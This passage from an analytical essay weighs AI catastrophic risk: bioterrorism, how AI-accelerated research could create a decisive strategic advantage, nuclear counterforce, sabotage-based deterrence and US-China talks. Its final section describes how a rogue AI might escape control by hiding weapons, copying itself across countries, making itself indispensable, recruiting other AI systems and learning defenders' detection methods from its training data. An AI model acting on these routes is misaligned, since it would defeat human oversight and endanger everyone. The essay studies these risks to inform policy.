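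The criticism applies much less to the people in Wei Dai's objection. Someone who doesn't care whether he lives was never held back by fear of infection, so better defenses don't remove a restraint on him. The Course Correct accepts that biotechnology differs from ordinary weapons in ways that make some defensive work very promising, and that it makes sense to think of one side as always defending when the threat is a lone bioterrorist. The case for masks and clean air is therefore strongest against attackers who can't be deterred.

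### Why have biological attacks been so rare?

The best evidence for optimism is that biological attacks stayed rare while genome sequencing became far cheaper, as Tabarrok points out. Manheim thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. According to Transformer, his answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon.

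Two well-known cases fit this explanation. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the will to use biological weapons but lacked the skill. It had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to use such weapons are not known to have killed anyone. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from an expert at an army laboratory, who would have had both the will and the skill.

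If both will and skill are necessary, the number of attacks depends roughly on how many people want to carry one out, multiplied by the share of them who can. We can't infer from a low number of attacks whether few people want to attack or few of them are able to. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being able to. Or suppose only one person wants to and has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.01 in both cases, so the record of attacks would look the same. But if AI raised each person's chance to one in ten, there would be about 100 capable attackers in the first case and probably none in the second.

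Cheap DNA sequencing is a poor test of what happens when skill becomes easier to get, because reading DNA was never the hardest part of making a weapon, and sequencing also helps defenders identify new diseases. The record is also short, since scientists first combined DNA from different organisms about 50 years ago. Fifty years without an attack that killed thousands would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a constant risk above about 6 percent a year. Most of those years also came before ordinary people could ask AI for expert help.

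## Could an AI lead become permanent before anyone matches it?

A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might be able to rule everyone, whereas a small group with a pathogen could kill a great many people but could hardly rule the survivors. An AI system that nobody controls might also gain that much power. The usual term for this kind of advantage, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The United States met neither condition in 1945, since it had only a handful of atomic bombs and lost its monopoly in four years.

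People who think AI could give somebody a permanent lead usually argue that AI will become good enough to do AI research, which will speed that research up. The developer with the best AI will speed up first, so its small lead will widen. That developer, or its government, will then use the better AI to build weapons, grow rich or win allies before rivals can copy, counter or deter it. Bostrom thought the size of the lead would depend heavily on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought there would probably be no second project close behind if this takes weeks, but that several would probably advance side by side if it takes decades.

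### How six months could become five years

Suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader but *L* years behind, and research now runs *r* times as fast as it used to. Then

gap, in years of progress at the old pace = *r* × *L*

If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. That is longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted, and five years before Hiroshima, nobody had built a working reactor.

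In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The result changes a lot if the follower speeds up too. Suppose the leader jumps to ten times the old pace while its rival is six months behind.

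| What the follower does | Gap in old-pace progress after 6 months | Same gap after 18 months | Gap in calendar time after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 5 years | 14 years | 17 months |
| Speeds up fivefold when it reaches the level where the leader sped up | 5 years | 10 years | 12 months |
| Speeds up tenfold when it reaches that level | 5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 6 months | 6 months | Under 3 weeks |

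A follower that gets the same boost six months late stays six months behind in calendar time. It is in danger only if the leader can use five years' worth of better technology to do something irreversible during those six months. If both sides speed up together, perhaps because they can buy the same AI tools, the lead shrinks to almost nothing.

Theft could also shrink the lead. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. If American developers really have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, a Chinese developer with a stolen model could run far fewer copies than its American rivals, and would be closer to the fivefold case than the tenfold one.

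### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where four researchers from the nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks in 2026. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

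At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lag is worth about 11 months of progress. That is a long way from five years.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

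Sceptics have other explanations for the faster progress. Ball (2026) reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that some credit Anthropic's spending on computing power, which has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because a company can also spend on experiments. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

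Naam's main objection is that AI does much worse in real research than in tests. Benchmarks suggest that the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person many hours. Models used inside Google reached that rate only on tasks that take a person around nine minutes, and those inside OpenAI only on tasks that take around 16 minutes. The benchmark estimates were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

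These figures conflict less with METR's than they seem to. A researcher can check a model's work and try again, so a model that often fails at hour-long tasks may still save that researcher most of a day. But Naam's numbers are a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, which predict that AI will soon be able to work without the researcher.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published such a forecast five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 percent. The forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, barring a substantial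 deliberate slowdown. They define that milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. They admit they don't know why the model had been wrong. The methods also share a lot of evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

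The same group had already changed its forecast in December 2025, when it moved superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2034, about three years later than its previous estimate, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds, but thinks it would be a mistake to rule out superintelligence that year. His view seems about right, since one heavily redacted report moved these forecasts by years and the next could move them again.

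### Experiments, factories and institutions

Even very fast researchers would not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if progress has doubled. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.

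Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the company gets no extra chips for experiments, then

speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in researchers' work)

Researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, 12 times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

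By the same arithmetic, a tenfold overall speedup would require algorithms to improve 14.5 to 19 times as fast, compared with 2.5 to 3 times for a doubling. Researchers would have to work roughly 210 to 360 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which might be enough. But those copies would need chips too, and the company would have to take some of them from experiments. The required speedup would be lower if the company had extra chips for experiments, and higher if there were a strict shortage of experiments.

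Turning a discovery into military power takes even longer. Suppose a new weapon normally needs four years of research and six of testing and production. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the weapon arrives after 6.4 years instead of ten. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist James Fearon and the defense analyst Paul Scharre, note that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. A rival could also see the factories being built.

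Armies also have to learn to use what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well militaries assimilate it rather than on the technology itself. He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani take much the same view of AI's effect on the whole economy.

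This is probably the best reason to doubt that a six-month lead would be decisive. But it applies poorly to software, because a leader could run a new cyberweapon on computers it already owns or improve the guidance of drones it has already built. AI could also take over some of the testing and paperwork that slow everything else, and a government that believed it was about to win or lose everything would probably skip steps.

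### Finding submarines and missiles

A country that has fallen far behind in AI can still threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish *subnuclear dominance*, in which a state can subdue its rivals in many ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a *strategic monopoly*, in which it no longer has to fear them. An AI-built cyberweapon that wrecked power grids might give a state subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly requires a way to destroy or stop nearly every nuclear missile.

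*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. Let *π* be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, *D* the damage if that fails, and *I* the cost of mounting the attack. The attacker breaks even when victory is worth

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth 102 when the chance of success is 50 percent, but only about 12 at 90 percent and about 2 at 99 percent. Better ways of finding submarines could therefore make war more tempting long before they were perfect.

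The same paper argues that a race to build AI with general human-level ability has no such restraint, because the loser would have no credible way to strike back. But the loser would still have its submarines and missiles, so the argument assumes that the winner's AI could counter them, which is the point in dispute.

Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science would already have reached a level otherwise expected 50 years after that submarine's retirement. Navies assume that detection will improve slowly, so even a much smaller speedup would upset their plans.

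Physics sets some limits, however. Navies look for submarines mainly by listening, and a quiet submarine in a noisy ocean may leave very little sound to analyze. Other signals are no easier to detect. A submarine's reactor gives off antineutrinos, which no shielding can stop, but nearly all of them also pass straight through a detector. At ten times the distance, a detector catches a hundredth as many. A Cold War study for the US government reached a rather negative conclusion about finding submarines this way, but *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea because detectors have improved. A better algorithm can find a faint pattern in the data, but someone would first have to build the detector that collects it.

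An attacker also has to find all the submarines at about the same time. If a country has five at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking each one, the chance of tracking all five is 59 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need a 98 percent chance of tracking each one. These figures assume the chances are independent, but a real breakthrough might expose every submarine at once.

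AI can search satellite images for trucks carrying missiles much faster than people can, but a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be up to 20 kilometers from where it was spotted by the time a long-range missile arrives half an hour later. The attacker would have to follow the truck continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight. The defender can hide trucks in tunnels, build decoys, and use its own AI to work out what the satellites can see.

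AI might also help a missile shield tell warheads from decoys. The shield would still need enough interceptors, and rivals would probably notice it being built in time to add missiles or find another way past it. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat all these approaches, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. His case is stronger for large arsenals than for small ones, since a country with two submarines has much less room for error.

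Even a state that only fears a disarming strike can be dangerous, because it might hand the decision to retaliate to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Such a system makes retaliation more certain, which helps deterrence, but it may also act on bad information. In the early 1980s a Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

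### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait to find out whether it can disarm them. A rival that controls a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that loses control of it could endanger everyone. Because each side expects sabotage, neither should try for a monopoly. The three call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

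In one proposed sequence of attacks, a state would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers, then secretly corrupt their training data or make their chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending a data center against all this would be very hard. Missiles can reach anything above ground, and a buried data center would take three to five times as long to build and still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

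Hendrycks and his coauthors believe that this standoff already exists by default but must be maintained. In their view, governments should agree on what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments should also put large data centers far from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. Inspections would let ordinary AI services run undisturbed. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

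Sabotage has slowed weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and the cyberattack on Iran's. It concludes that a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

The first of these conditions may be the hardest to meet. Satellites can find a giant data center, but they can't detect better methods for using it. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, could not measure the company's speedup with any precision. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

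Even with perfect information, rivals would need to agree on when a project becomes intolerable. AI research speeds up gradually, without a line as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the threat works only if governments believe that continuing carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. They also expect better chips and algorithms to make any standoff temporary, because a dangerous project will need less equipment and be easier to hide.

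Faster research gives rivals less time to disrupt a project. If a project takes 12 months and rivals have a 10 percent chance of seriously disrupting it each month, it has a 28 percent chance of finishing without a serious disruption. If AI shortens the work to three months, the chance is 73 percent. Rivals are therefore least likely to disrupt the project when it is most dangerous. A rival that understands this will want to strike early, for much the same reason that some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

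Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a serious drawback, though they note that an unrestrained race also risks escalation. A country with a second-strike force can wait because that force would survive an attack, whereas sabotage works only before the rival finishes. The arrangement would therefore probably be less stable than the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests, although the threat might still allow time for negotiation.

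### Can the United States and China agree to hold back?

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary pause, because armies want the very capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause, to find how harmful racing must be before pausing serves their own interests.

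A simpler calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose domination is worth 10 to a state, losing control of the AI would cost it 100, and *q* is the chance that racing ends in loss of control. If the rival has paused, racing brings an expected

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*

This is negative once *q* is above about 9 percent, so a state that believes the risk is higher has no reason to cheat. But if the rival is already racing, pausing removes only part of the danger and may let the rival win the prize. Two states with the same beliefs about the risk could both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

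Current signs of what the United States and China expect are mixed. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

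The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

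A channel for incidents might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The talks are evidence that both governments see a shared danger, but neither has yet agreed to train smaller models, admit inspectors or slow down.

AI companies have gone a little further in public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for developers to slow down together, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Anthropic's research was getting faster during the same months.

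A leader could also try to make its lead less frightening to rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers steps the United States could take, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, or using hardware to prevent certain capabilities. These steps would reassure rivals only if they believed a later government couldn't quietly reverse them, and they might doubt that because software is easy to change.

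### When the adversary is an AI

So far the leader has been a state, which has cities, citizens and an economy to protect. Tabarrok's explanation for past stability relies on attackers of this kind, but O'Keefe replies that an AI might not need defenses against its own weapons. Unlike computers, people need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. His deliberately crude example is an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Survivors would need sealed buildings and enormous resources, while the machines could keep operating much as before.

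He also gives reasons people might be unable to turn an AI's other weapons against it. The AI could keep them secret longer than states have usually managed. It could base them on science that people can't easily understand, or design them so that only an AI can operate them. Or it could win before anybody had time to copy them.

Computers have weaknesses too. They depend on power stations, cooling, spare parts and chip factories, and people run all of these. A plague that killed the technicians would soon shut down the AI that released it. O'Keefe allows for this, since his example applies only to an AI that no longer needs human labor. How safe people are therefore depends partly on how far robots and automated factories have advanced, which governments can monitor. People could also fight an AI without copying its weapons, by cutting the power to its data centers.

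That last option gets harder if the AI has copied itself to computers in many countries, or if hospitals and banks can no longer work without it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies might keep handing decisions to AI because their competitors had done so, until switching the systems off would be a disaster. An AI in that position would not need a superior weapon, and someone comparing attackers' and defenders' costs would see nothing unusual.

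If many developers have models of similar ability and one model goes out of control, defenders could use the others to find and stop it. The short gaps between today's best models are therefore encouraging. But this defense works only if the other systems stay under human control. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one may be present in several. A rogue AI might also persuade some of the other systems to help it, as Cortés persuaded the Tlaxcalans.

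Threatening an AI may not work well either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. An AI with a lasting goal presumably has something to lose, since it can't pursue the goal after someone shuts it down. But an AI with copies elsewhere loses little when someone shuts down one of them, and sanctions and lawsuits don't deter it.

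The paper recommends studying such systems on computers cut off from every network, and preparing teams and equipment in advance. It also points out that defenders face a new problem, because developers train AI on text that includes the methods people use to detect malicious behavior, and even their public debates about how to respond. The Ngāpuhi had to find out for themselves how other tribes had rebuilt their forts, but an AI could start with a fairly complete description of the defenses against it.
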